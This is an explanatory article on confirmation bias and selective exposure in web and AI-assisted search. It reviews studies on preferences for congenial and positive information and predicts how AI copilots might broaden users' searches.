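# Confirmation bias in AI-assisted search, and whether a copilot can correct it

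## What selective exposure is, and what an AI search assistant does

Selective exposure means choosing information based on what one already believes, wants or has decided. Social psychologists have measured it since the 1950s, mostly by offering people a list of articles and counting how many of their picks agree with them. It is part of confirmation bias, the wider tendency to seek, read and remember evidence in ways that favour one's existing beliefs. Many people now look things up by asking an AI assistant, a program built on a language model, which has learned to write from a large amount of text. The assistant writes an answer, whereas a search engine traditionally returned a list of links.

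When a man who drinks five cups of coffee a day asks an assistant about caffeine, his fondness for coffee can influence the search from the moment he words the question. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked people to look up the health effects of caffeine, and some of the search terms already leaned to one side. Scientific American quotes "caffeine negative effects" from one participant and "benefits of caffeine" from others. The answer may then lean the same way, since the most direct reply to a request for benefits is a list of benefits. Of the sources linked in the answer, he may open the one whose title is most favorable to coffee, or none. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, cites an earlier study in which people clicked an ordinary search result 8% of the time when the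 page carried an AI summary and 15% of the time when it did not. As he reads, he may find the reassuring paragraph sound and the worrying one weak. His next question builds on what he took from the last answer. If the assistant keeps bringing up his blood pressure, he can switch to another.

Psychologists know most about the middle of this sequence, the choosing and reading of sources, because they built their experiments to measure it.

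### Dissonance and the standard experiment

Those experiments are based on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. According to the theory, a person whose thoughts clash ("I smoke" and "smoking is dangerous") feels an unpleasant tension, called dissonance, and tries to get rid of it. One way is to control what information they take in. The theory predicts that once people commit to an attitude, belief or decision, they will gather information that supports it and neglect information that does not. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) traces the suspicion that people do this back much further, to William James and Francis Bacon. Festinger explained the habit, and his explanation predicts when it should be strong.

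The standard experiment runs as follows.

1. Participants take a position. They decide whether the defendant in a mock trial is guilty, say what they think about abortion, or report whether they smoke.
2. The researcher offers them a list of articles on the same issue, usually as titles or abstracts that make plain which side each article takes. Typically half support the participant's position and half contradict it.
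3. Participants choose the articles they want to receive.
4. The researcher counts the choices on each side.

In studies of selective exposure, information is congenial if it supports a participant's position and uncongenial if it challenges it. Participants show a congeniality bias when they choose more congenial than uncongenial information. In an early study, from 1961, Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose between speeches for either view. The mothers overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their own view.

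The count means little unless the list offers both sides. If Nixon's supporters paid less attention than other voters to attacks on him, that would look like selective exposure, but Hart and colleagues point out that those supporters may simply have followed the news less.

Early results were mixed. Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965 and found that laboratory experiments with a free choice contradicted Festinger's prediction as often as they supported it. They found considerable one-sided exposure in daily life, but attributed it to people's surroundings, where congenial information predominates anyway. This is known as de facto selective exposure. Two reviews in the mid-1980s, covering about twice as many reports, found more support for Festinger and concluded that the bias appears more under some conditions, such as strong commitment, than under others. Hart and colleagues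 later pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants and found a moderate preference for congenial information on average.

De facto exposure probably matters more in a search than it did in the laboratory, because searchers partly determine what information they see. Someone who asks for the benefits of caffeine and gets a page of benefits has no unwelcome articles to avoid. The standard experiment misses this because it gives people a balanced list to choose from. Hart and colleagues even excluded studies in which people chose questions to ask, because a question can bring back an unwelcome answer. For example, a person who suspects a stranger is an extravert and asks "Do you enjoy parties?" may hear "no". Asking such questions is a positive test strategy, which can look like bias even when the person has no wish to be right. Estimates from the older literature therefore can't simply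 be applied to search queries like the one about caffeine, which need to be studied directly.

Dissonance has also lost some support as an explanation. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed experiments in which researchers got people to act against their own attitudes. Participants shifted their attitudes to match their actions only when they had acted freely and could have foreseen a bad result, which gave them some reason to feel foolish. The shift disappeared if they had another way to reassure themselves that they were not fools, so a clash between two beliefs was not enough to cause it. Kunda concluded that the wish to reach a particular conclusion drove the shift. On that account, a student looking up caffeine for an essay has little reason to avoid bad news about it, while the man who drinks five cups a day has some.

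### Wanting to be right and wanting to find out

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. In Kunda's account, it works mostly through memory. A person who wants to believe something searches for facts and rules that would support it and assembles them into a case that might persuade a neutral observer. The person does not notice that the search was lopsided, or that a different wish would have turned up different facts, and so keeps an "illusion of objectivity". But people who cannot put together a plausible case tend to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

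Caffeine is one of the classic test cases. In work Kunda published in 1987, participants read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of it were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy and light consumers did not differ among men, and they differed among women only when the article described the health risk as serious. The heavy consumers were therefore probably not just reasoning from an earlier belief that caffeine was harmless, since men who consumed a lot presumably believed the same. In a later experiment, Sherman and Kunda gave people a detailed description of a study linking caffeine to the progress of a disease. Those with something to lose from the result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods. They still rated its stronger parts above its weaker ones, so they read with some care despite their bias.

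Kunda mostly left aside experiments on what information people choose to see. The same wish can drive both selective exposure, which concerns whether the coffee drinker opens a page, and motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, which concerns what he does with the page once it is open.

Hart and colleagues explain the choice of information by two motives. The defence motive, the wish to feel that one's view is right, should push people towards congenial material. The accuracy motive, the wish to find out what is true, should push them towards the most useful material, whether or not it is congenial. Researchers can strengthen the accuracy motive by offering a prize for a correct decision. They can also change which side's material is useful. People who expect to debate an issue choose more uncongenial material because they will need to know the opponent's arguments, whereas people about to write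 an essay supporting their own view choose more congenial material. However, Kunda notes several studies in which incentives or urgings to be accurate left a bias in place, apparently because the participants had no better way of reasoning available.

The defence motive is more complicated for health questions. *When freedom of choice leads to bias* (2022) separates the wish to defend one's opinion from the wish to defend a good picture of one's health. An article that finds coffee harmless satisfies both wishes in a coffee drinker who already thinks so. The wishes should conflict in someone who drinks coffee but thinks it harmful, because the same article would contradict their opinion and reassure them about their health. Whether an article counts as "congenial" therefore depends on which wish the researcher has measured.

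Not every slanted search comes from a defence motive. In general, fewer than a tenth of Leung and Urminsky's participants said they had worded a search to confirm what they believed. This matters for remedies because someone who worded a question carelessly may welcome a broader answer that someone defending a view would resist.

### The effect size d

Experiments on selective exposure count different things, such as articles chosen, ratings of interest or minutes spent reading. To compare them, researchers turn each result into an effect size, d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores:

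d = (average for congenial − average for uncongenial) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary around the average. Suppose participants can choose any of ten articles, five on each side. On average they choose 3.0 that agree with them and 2.5 that disagree, with a standard deviation of 1.4. The difference of 0.5, divided by 1.4, gives a d of about 0.36. These figures are invented, but 0.36 is also the overall average that Hart and colleagues report. A d of zero would mean no preference, and a negative d would mean that people prefer material they disagree with.

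When people can take only one of two items, Hart and colleagues calculate the effect size, d, from the odds of choosing the congenial item. If 66 people in 100 choose it, the odds are 66 ÷ 34, or 1.94. They divide the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.66, by 1.81 to get a d of about 0.37, so an effect of that size means roughly a two-to-one split. This split describes the group as a whole, and could occur whether everyone leans slightly or a few people lean strongly.

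### How an assistant produces an answer

Conversational search is asking a language model questions in ordinary sentences and reading its written answers. Sometimes the model answers from what it learned in training, and then there may be no source to open. When it uses the web, it first turns the message into search queries. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's query into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. In its advice to website owners, Google describes a similar step called query fan-out, in which the model generates related queries and runs them at the same time. For long research reports, the number of queries can reach the hundreds, according to Google's *AI in Search*.

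The search system then retrieves pages that match, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. The answer links to some of the pages it used. OpenAI warns that these citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises users to open a source and check that it supports the answer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, ChatGPT takes the whole chat into account when answering a follow-up question. An early slant therefore tends to affect later answers.

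Query fan-out could offset or reinforce the slant of a one-sided question. If the coffee drinker asks about benefits, the model might add a query about risks and retrieve a broader range of pages than the question alone would suggest. It might instead add only queries about other benefits and retrieve more pages that are just as one-sided. The design allows both, so only tests of actual answers can show which happens.

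An AI overview is a machine-written summary that appears above the usual search results without the user asking for it. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) describes the overview as a different experience from a chatbot, with a customised version of Google's Gemini model working alongside its existing ranking systems. That distinction has since become less clear. Google also built AI Mode, a separate page for back-and-forth questions, and in 2026 it combined the two into one flow, according to the blog article *How Google AI Mode works and how it is evolving in 2026* (2026).

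A copilot is an assistant that works beside the user during a search, whether it answers, coaches or argues. Researchers use the word more broadly than as the name of Microsoft's chatbot. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) compared a copilot that coaches with other search designs. Some participants saw ten plain links for a medical question, such as whether traction helps low back pain. Others saw the links with an AI overview on top. Another group had the links, the overview and a chat panel running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which avoided answering the medical question and suggested ways of checking sources, such as leaving a page to see what others say about it. This copilot had access only to what participants typed into the chat, not to their queries, clicks or results, so it could not detect that the coffee drinker had asked only about benefits unless he mentioned it.

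### How many people search this way

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent detailed figures for the United States, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026.

| What people do | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Read AI summaries at the top of search results | 60% |
| Use an AI chatbot at all | 49% |
| Use a chatbot to search for information | 42% |
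| Use a chatbot at least once a day | 24% |
| Get medical advice from a chatbot | 20% |
| Get diet and fitness information from a chatbot | 20% |
| Get news from a chatbot | 13% |

In the summer of 2024, the share who had ever used a chatbot was 33%, though Pew worded the question a little differently then. Searching for information is the most common use Pew asked about, and 86% of chatbot users do it. Among users, 58% say chatbots make them better informed, and 10% say less informed. These are impressions, and a person whose searches kept returning answers that matched their views might well feel informed too.

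ChatGPT has by far the largest reach, at 44% of adults, ahead of Gemini at 24%, Microsoft's Copilot at 17% and Meta AI at 14%. Grok, Claude and Character.ai each reach less than a tenth. These shares add up to more than twice the 49% of adults who use any chatbot, so users average more than two each. A coffee drinker who dislikes one assistant's answer about caffeine quite likely already uses another they could ask.

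## How strong the preference for agreeable information is

When a list offers both sides, people take about two congenial items for every uncongenial one. Reversing the earlier conversion turns the average d of 0.36, from the meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Hart and colleagues, back into odds:

odds = exp(0.36 × π/√3) = exp(0.653) = 1.92

The preference amounts to about 66 agreeable choices in 100. The conversion uses the constant π/√3, about 1.81, which is the standard deviation of the logistic curve that statisticians often assume lies behind a choice between two options. Dolores Albarracín, who worked on the meta-analysis, put the result more hopefully, telling the University of Illinois News Bureau that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three.

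Hart and colleagues also describe people as almost twice as likely to select congenial information, which is easy to misread because the figure behind it, 1.92, is an odds ratio. In some of the studies, participants could take articles from both sides. If half of them took an uncongenial article, an odds ratio of 1.92 would mean that 66% took a congenial one, which is about a third more people, not almost twice as many.

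The average is precise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.39, but the results behind it vary widely. Hart and colleagues calculated a separate d for each of 300 groups of participants. Their measure of variation between the groups was 1,355, whereas chance alone would produce about 299. In Brock's 1965 study of smoking, one group of smokers had a d of 3.32. In a study by Berkowitz from the same year, a group that had just received support for its position had a d of −1.50, a strong preference for information favoring the other side.

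The participants were university students in 84% of the groups, and the typical list held two articles on each side. Half of the results date from 1981 or earlier. Laboratory and field studies gave the same average, 0.36, which is some reassurance that the laboratory did not create the effect. The average was larger, 0.66, in groups that were not made up purely of students, but there were only 13 of these. It also varied by topic, from 0.48 for religion and values and 0.46 for politics to 0.36 for personal health and development and 0.20 for business decisions. The preference would probably be near the overall average in a search about caffeine and above it in a search about abortion.

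### When the preference grows, shrinks or reverses

Hart and colleagues tested which conditions change the size of the bias, first across all 300 groups and then using only studies that compared different levels of a condition. The second test is safer because studies with committed participants may differ from other studies in many ways besides commitment. The table shows the results of the second test. Its last column applies the formula above, treating each choice as if it were between two items.

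| Condition | Level | d | Congenial choices in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | High | 0.43 | 69 |
| | Moderate | 0.24 | 61 |
| | Low | 0.15 | 57 |
| Relevance to lasting values | High | 0.80 | 81 |
| | Low | 0.33 | 65 |
| Closed-mindedness | High | 0.69 | 78 |
| | Low | 0.11 | 55 |
| Confidence in the view | High | 0.19 | 59 |
| | Low | 0.53 | 72 |
| Quality of congenial information | High | 0.55 | 73 |
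| | Low | −0.01 | 50 |
| More useful for the current goal | Congenial side | 0.54 | 73 |
| | Both equally | 0.19 | 59 |
| | Uncongenial side | −0.39 | 33 |
| Received just before choosing | Challenge | 0.27 | 62 |
| | Neither | 0.15 | 57 |
| | Support | 0.16 | 57 |

Usefulness is the only condition here that clearly reverses the preference. When information from the side participants disagreed with was more useful for their next task, they chose it two-thirds of the time. This doesn't require an open mind, since some participants were preparing for a debate and others had to write an essay against their own view. They still ended up with the opposing arguments in front of them, which most appeals to fairness don't achieve.

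Raising the stakes affected the bias much less. Hart and colleagues found an average bias of 0.22 for issues that could affect participants' own lives or winnings and 0.28 for issues that could not, which were too close to distinguish. Across all 300 groups, one of the two statistical methods gave a larger bias for high-stakes issues, but this difference disappeared after accounting for how closely an issue touched people's values. So people with a lot at stake do not necessarily search more evenly. This fits the studies Kunda reviewed in which incentives for accuracy did not eliminate bias.

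Commitment to a view tends to strengthen the preference for agreeable information, while confidence in it tends to weaken that preference. Committed people have defended the view in public, put effort into it or tied it to their self-worth, and this attachment makes a challenge more unpleasant. Confident people believe their view is correct, and those who expect to be able to answer an objection have less reason to avoid it. Commitment and confidence often occur together, as Hart and colleagues acknowledge, so it is hard to predict how someone who has both will search. Under either explanation, people who care little about an issue should show a weak bias. *Are you always ignoring attitude-challenging messages?*, an eye-tracking experiment on Chinese readers of news that hardly concerned them, is consistent with that, since agreement was not the main factor in their choices.

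The congeniality bias was larger when the uncongenial material came from an expert (0.38) than when it came from a novice or a peer (0.13), although this difference is less secure than the one for congenial material. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people mainly wanted the truth, since a strong source on the other side should then attract them. People have little reason to prefer either side when the material is poor, because it neither threatens their views nor reassures them.

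The rows on support and challenge need the most caution. According to the summary of the meta-analysis, the bias is weaker when people have just received support. This was true across all groups, with an effect of 0.16 after support and 0.38 after neither support nor challenge, but the difference disappeared in studies that compared these conditions directly. In a 1966 experiment by Sears, participants who had just heard a summing-up that agreed with them leaned towards information favouring the other side (−0.40), while those who had heard one that disagreed leaned towards information favouring their own (0.53). An assistant that opened by acknowledging the coffee drinker's view might benefit from the same effect, but the pooled data do not establish that it exists.

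Some of these rows also depend on very little data, with just six groups at each level for both value relevance and closed-mindedness. Together, the conditions linked to the defence motive accounted for 13% of the variation among the 300 results, and those linked to the accuracy motive for another 7%. Part of the remainder is chance, and nobody has explained the rest.

### Publication bias and replications

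A meta-analysis exaggerates an effect if journals publish the striking results but not the weak ones. Hart and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which shows each study's result against its sample size. Results vary more among small studies than large ones, so the points should form a funnel, with a gap if small studies with weak results went unpublished. The researchers saw no gap, and another plot showed that the results followed a normal curve, as expected if none were missing.

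The unpublished work they found also shows little sign of publication bias. Seven groups from dissertations and theses averaged 1.00, far above the 0.35 of journal articles, and eight from other unpublished documents averaged 0.28. Hart and colleagues suggest that the long dispute over selective exposure made editors willing to print null results. This is decent but not conclusive evidence against a serious distortion, because they judged the funnel plot by eye and only 15 of the 300 groups were unpublished, a small sample of the unpublished results that may exist.

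Some of the details have fared less well in replications. FORRT, a project that catalogues attempts to repeat published studies, has an entry for *Selective exposure and information quantity* that records a successful replication in 2015 and a failed one in 2023. The original 2008 experiment, which the meta-analysis includes, tested how the number of available articles changes the preference for agreeable ones. Another entry, *Threat, Authoritarianism, and Selective Exposure to Information*, concerns work by Lavine and colleagues from 2005. Klebba and Winter tested the same idea in 2024 with online information and did not find that threats made people with authoritarian attitudes more selective. Hart and colleagues had counted thinking about one's own death, as in Lavine's work, as a source of high commitment, so this failure weakens some of the evidence on commitment but does not change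 the average preference.

The newest experiments test whether people's attitudes affect the format in which they choose to read about a topic. Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, offered participants a short story, a journalistic report or a fact sheet, all written by ChatGPT. Every text presented refugees favourably, so participants could choose only the format. In the first experiment, with 548 people, the odds of picking a story or report over the fact sheet rose by about half for each standard deviation of warmth towards refugees. People with cooler attitudes, for whom every text was uncongenial, leaned towards the fact sheet. A second experiment with 1,023 people did not confirm the pattern, though it held when the researchers pooled the two. If the pattern is real, people may be more willing to read about an unwelcome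 view in plain facts than in a moving story.

### Seeking support and avoiding challenge

An average d of 0.36 doesn't show whether people seek out information that supports their views or avoid information that challenges them, because either would produce the same difference.

Freedman and Sears attributed one-sided exposure in daily life to people's surroundings and doubted that opposing views put people off. In their 1965 review, they denied that experiments had shown "a general psychological tendency to avoid nonsupportive" information. Their follow-up, *Selective Exposure to Information* (Sears and Freedman, 1967), treats separately whether people's views match the slant of the information that reaches them and whether people prefer it that way. The later average of 0.36 comes from studies that offered both sides, so it counts against Freedman and Sears on preference, but it does not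 show that people avoided opposing information.

Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, measured attraction to agreeable information separately from avoidance of disagreeable information. In early 2005 he recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, the left-leaning AlterNet and the right-leaning WorldNetDaily. Each chose a political issue that interested them, such as gay marriage, and saw the headline, source and a two-line excerpt for five current news stories. They ticked the ones they wanted to read. Then they rated separately how much support for their own opinion and how much challenge to it they expected in each story, so a story could score high on both. Afterwards they had 15 minutes to read the stories they had ticked.

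Each extra point of expected support, on a scale from 2 to 10, raised the odds of choosing a story by about 28%. Each extra point of expected challenge lowered them by about 6%, but that drop was only marginally significant. Once people had opened a story, they spent about 9% longer on it for each extra point of challenge they found, and about 2% longer for each point of support. They may have spent some of the extra time looking for flaws, a habit known as biased assimilation.

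Readers of partisan sites should be among the most selective people a study could recruit, and three-fifths of these participants called themselves strong partisans. Garrett argues that if even they barely avoided stories that challenged their views, ordinary readers probably avoid such stories less. One weakness of the design is that participants rated the stories after choosing them, so they could have talked themselves into expecting support from the ones they picked.

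Other evidence shows more avoidance, mostly where people are offered only the opposing view or can easily decline. Frimer and colleagues (2017) offered people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate a chance to win money for hearing from their opponents. Most declined, and according to PsyPost (2017) about a third accepted, whatever their politics. Hart and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of HIV-prevention programmes in which about a quarter of eligible people declined to take part, with refusal more likely among those who rarely used condoms. Garrett's participants, by contrast, chose among ordinary news stories that mixed viewpoints. He expected that people would choose a source that almost always agrees with them if the only alternative were one that almost never does.

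People can also avoid a challenge by leaving. In *Partisan temporal selective news avoidance*, Heseltine, Barnehl and Wojcieszak analysed more than 27 million web visits by 2,462 Americans over nine months. According to Petrova's account of the results in *Democrats and Republicans show different reactions to unfavorable news* (2026), both Democrats and Republicans ended a news session sooner after reading a story that was negative about their own party. Democrats who read such a story on a mainstream or unaligned site were also slightly more likely to move to a left-leaning one. The data come from 2019 and cover only desktop and laptop computers. They are also hard to compare with Garrett's reading times, because bad news about one's party differs from an argument against one's opinion, and volunteers in a study have reasons to stay that people at home don't.

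How clearly a text shows which side it takes may matter as much as either motive. In *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement*, Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan (2026) built a copy of a social media site and filled it with equal numbers of left- and right-leaning posts by politicians. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini classified the posts, and the researchers checked its labels. Participants in one British and three American studies scrolled for two minutes. They saw roughly the first 100 characters of each post and could click to read the rest, like it or share it. For each standard deviation further right a participant was, the odds of expanding a right-leaning post rather than a left-leaning one rose by only about 8%, while the odds of liking or sharing one nearly doubled.

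People therefore read more widely than their likes suggest, but this result does not refute the two-to-one ratio. The titles in the standard experiment make each article's side obvious, whereas the opening words of a politician's post may not. Barrie and colleagues expect a stronger effect on reading where the slant is easier to see. An expanded post also takes a second or two to read, compared with several minutes for an article.

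### What people click in real searches

Search engines allow a direct test of Freedman and Sears's idea about surroundings, because researchers can record both what people saw and what they did with it. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues had volunteers install a browser extension that saved their Google results during the 2018 and 2020 US election seasons. It collected about 105,000 results pages from 276 people in the first season and 228,000 from 459 people in the second. The researchers scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans), then compared the average strong Republican with the average strong Democrat.

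| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News sites opened from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| News sites visited in all browsing | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups nearly the same news, and the wording of their queries, their age and other characteristics accounted for much of the small difference. The gap was wider in what people clicked on, and wider still in their browsing as a whole, where they could go straight to a favourite site. In this setting, most of the slant came from people's own choices rather than from what they were shown, the reverse of what Freedman and Sears described. After Robertson and colleagues allowed for the queries, strong Republicans still clicked on more right-leaning sites than independents did, but strong Democrats did not reliably click on more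 left-leaning sites than independents.

All these gaps are small on a scale two points wide, and they are based on each site's reputation rather than the content of the page someone opened. Other field studies also find modest effects. Peterson, Goel and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan selective exposure in online news consumption*, estimated that partisans' news reading in the 2016 campaign was two to three times as segregated as earlier work had suggested, but still called the level modest. Most of the sources partisans visited differed little in slant, which limits how segregated their reading could be. An average can also hide a minority with strong habits. *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption* (2021) cites work by Guess in which a small group of highly partisan, active users produced a disproportionate share of the traffic to slanted sites.

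Search seems to broaden what people read, compared with the other ways they reach news. *Google, How Should I Vote?* (2024) reviews experiments with mock results pages, in which users preferred results that matched their views and spent longer on them. It also reviews studies of everyday browsing, which link search engines to less selective exposure and a more varied mix of news. These findings are compatible, because a person may favour the agreeable links on a results page and still meet more disagreement there than on the sites they would have visited directly.

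Robertson's data predate AI overviews and assistants. They describe a search engine that returned much the same news to everyone and let users choose among the results. An assistant that writes a single answer makes part of that choice for the user.

### Five predictions for copilots

None of the studies above tested a copilot. The predictions below are inferences from their results, and experiments could prove any of them wrong.

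1. **An answer that presents both sides will remove the selection of sources but not biased reading.** A user who reads one balanced answer has no list from which to pick the agreeable half. The bias has other places to act, however. Hart and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a congeniality bias in memory as well, with a d of 0.23, though flaws in the older studies inflated that figure. The prediction fails if users judge and remember both halves of such an answer equally well.

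2. **The bias will return wherever the user still has a choice.** In an AI-assisted search that means the wording of the question, the links opened, the follow-up question and the assistant itself. It should be strongest where the user can see which side an option is on and the topic touches their values, and it may be hard to detect where neither holds. A copilot tested only on questions that nobody cares about will therefore look better than it would on gun control.

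3. **Adding the other side will cost an assistant fewer users than replacing the user's side with it.** Garrett's readers wanted support much more than they minded challenge. A coffee drinker who asks about benefits should accept an answer that lists them and then turns to blood pressure. He should be more inclined to leave if the answer skips the benefits and starts with the risks.

4. **Giving users a task that needs opposing evidence will work better than telling them that accuracy matters.** Usefulness reversed the preference in the meta-analysis, and personal stakes did not reliably reduce it. A copilot that offers to prepare the coffee drinker for his doctor's likely objections should get him to open more uncongenial sources than one that reminds him how important his health is.

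5. **Users will reply more often to answers they disagree with, and the extra replies will not show that they are open to persuasion.** Buder and colleagues (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, ran three experiments with 320 German students in a discussion forum. The more a comment clashed with a student's attitude, the more likely the student was to answer it. The tendency was stronger when the forum was friendly to the student's views, and there it went along with attitudes becoming more extreme. A chat window invites replies in the same way, so a company that counts messages could mistake an argument for a success.

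## Three things a preference for positive information can mean

Hart and colleagues measured a two-to-one preference for information that agrees with people's existing views. Health-search researchers more often report a preference for "positive" information, which can mean three things. People may have a yes-answer bias, a preference for results that answer a yes-no question with yes, whatever they believed beforehand. They may prefer good news, such as a page that describes a symptom as harmless. Or they may prefer results that agree with them, which is the congeniality bias again.

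Suppose the coffee drinker asks "Does coffee damage the heart?" and suspects that nobody knows. His results include three articles, headed "Yes, coffee damages the heart", "No, coffee is safe for the heart" and "The studies are too weak to tell". A yes-answer bias would draw him to the first article, a wish for good news to the second, and a congeniality bias to the third.

Most experiments offer only two kinds of result, for and against, so at least two of the three preferences always favour the same kind. When someone who trusts a treatment asks whether it works, all three favour results that support it. If that person clicks on an enthusiastic article, the researcher can't tell which preference led to the click.

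### Answers that say yes

For *Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (2013), Ryen White of Microsoft Research studied how people search for answers to yes-no health questions. White surveyed people about their past searches, had human judges label a search engine's captions and results, and analysed a large log of searches on that engine.

Leaning towards yes is sensible if yes is usually the right answer. White therefore had physicians answer the questions to estimate the base rate, the share of questions whose correct answer is yes. Searchers favoured positive results more than the base rate justified. The search engine's results also usually supported yes, whether or not it was correct. Around half of the answers people settled on were wrong.

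In a follow-up, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* (2014), White used a balanced set of yes-no medical questions. Searching changed people's beliefs only slightly, and more often towards yes. The order of the results could shift some beliefs, but even a favourable order did not remove the lean towards yes. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues report in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017) how accurately participants answered when White slanted the results towards the right answer and put the results supporting it on top. Participants answered 75% of questions correctly when the truth was yes, but at most 63% when it was no.

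It is hard to say how much of this lean is a wish for good news. One of White's questions was whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack, and few people would hope for a yes. Another was whether mono, a common viral infection, causes bruising in children. A parent whose child has mono and bruises might well hope for a yes, because it would rule out something worse.

White and Horvitz, in *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search*, asked people what they believed before each search, so a preference for agreement can be separated from the other two meanings. They chose 201 treatments covered by Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical trials on a question. A third of the treatments help, a third do not, and a third have inconclusive evidence. Participants recruited online rated the chance that a treatment works from 0 to 100, looked through Bing results, and rated it again.

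Before the search, ratings averaged 61, although only a third of the treatments had been shown to work. After the search, ratings rose in 53% of cases and fell in 17%. Bing's results encouraged the increase. Outside judges rated the pages on the same scale, and the top eight pages for treatments that do not work averaged 57. White and Horvitz then repeated the experiment with equal numbers of results for each side in random order. Ratings still rose in 43% of cases and fell in 25%.

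The table shows what share of people's clicks on pages that took a side went to pages saying the treatment helps.

| Belief before searching | Bing's own results | Balanced results in random order |
|---|---|---|
| It does not help | 39% | 35% |
| Undecided | 61% | 59% |
| It helps | 75% | 70% |

Undecided people had no view to agree with, yet they preferred pages saying that the treatment helps. Prior belief made a larger difference: the share was 35% among doubters and 70% among believers. The two columns are too close to distinguish statistically, so the skew in Bing's results does not explain why people clicked as they did. But we can't tell from these figures whether people preferred "yes" answers or good news, since "yes, it helps" is both.

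People also spent about 40 seconds on pages that agreed with them and 30 on pages that did not. In Garrett's study, readers of political news spent slightly longer on stories that challenged their views. White and Horvitz doubted that their participants cared much about the treatments, so the participants may have had little urge to look for flaws in an opposing page.

Searching did not make these participants more accurate overall, because they changed right answers to wrong ones about as often as the reverse. They were right 36% of the time before searching, and Bing's top result was right 34% of the time. Guessing among the three possible answers would have been right 33% of the time.

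Pogacar and colleagues tested how much the mix of correct and incorrect search results affects people's answers. Sixty students judged ten treatments, five that help and five that do not, as helpful, unhelpful or inconclusive. Each student judged two treatments without search results and eight with ten results each, of which eight supported either the right or the wrong conclusion. Students were right 43% of the time without results, 65% when most results were correct and 23% when most were incorrect. One treatment was caffeine for asthma, which helps, according to the Cochrane review. Only one of the twelve students who judged it without results answered correctly, compared with 79% of those who saw mostly correct results.

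Students also leaned towards "helpful". After reading search results, they called treatments helpful 196 times and unhelpful 129 times, though half of the treatments were unhelpful and the results were slanted towards each side equally often. Pogacar and colleagues conclude that people want treatments to work. The pages they used may also explain the lean. For some treatments, they could not find eight pages saying that the treatment does not work, so they used pages listing side effects or possible harms instead. A page about side effects is weaker evidence that a treatment doesn't work than a success story is that it does.

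### Testing an idea by looking for cases that fit

People can also favor positive information simply because of how they test ideas. In a positive test strategy, they test an idea by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that this strategy explains much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias.

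The best-known demonstration is a task that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" will typically try 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24, and hear "yes" each time. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so no set that increases by two could have exposed the mistake. The person needed to try a set they expected to break the rule, such as 2, 4, 7.

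Wason designed the task so that positive tests would mislead. Klayman and Ha show that in many ordinary situations they are the better choice, by comparing the chance that each kind of test will prove an idea wrong. A positive test proves it wrong when a case that fits the idea lacks the expected property, and z⁺ is the probability of that. A negative test proves it wrong when a case that does not fit the idea has the property anyway, with probability z⁻. If a fraction p of all cases have the property, and the idea picks out the same fraction, then:

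z⁺ = z⁻ × (1 − p) ÷ p

Positive tests are therefore more likely to reveal a mistake whenever the property is present in fewer than half of all cases.

Suppose a woman suspects that she gets a migraine every day she drinks coffee and on no other days. In this invented example, she drinks coffee on 10 days out of 100 and has a migraine on 10, and 4 of those days have both. If she checks a random coffee day, she has a 6 in 10 chance of finding no migraine. If she checks a random day without coffee, she has only a 6 in 90 chance of finding one. Checking a coffee day is therefore nine times as likely to show her that she is wrong. Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, likewise find this positive test strategy close to optimal as long as each possible hypothesis covers fewer than half of the cases.

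The strategy fails when the idea is too narrow. If any drink with caffeine gives the woman migraines, every coffee day will confirm her suspicion, and she won't discover that tea causes them too until she looks at days without coffee.

It also works only if a test can come out negative. A diary meets this condition because it will record the coffee days on which the woman had no migraine. But if she types "does coffee cause migraines" into a search engine, the results may favour yes whether or not that is the right answer, as White found for other health questions. The search then looks like a test but has little chance of proving her wrong. This is an inference from two lines of research, neither of which tested it directly.

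Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task, run by Tweney and colleagues, that helped people find the rule. Instead of answering yes or no, the experimenters labelled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED". Participants then looked for sets that fitted each label, so they tested both sides of the rule with the strategy they already used. Someone searching about coffee could try something similar by asking whether it damages the heart and then whether it protects it.

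### Good news

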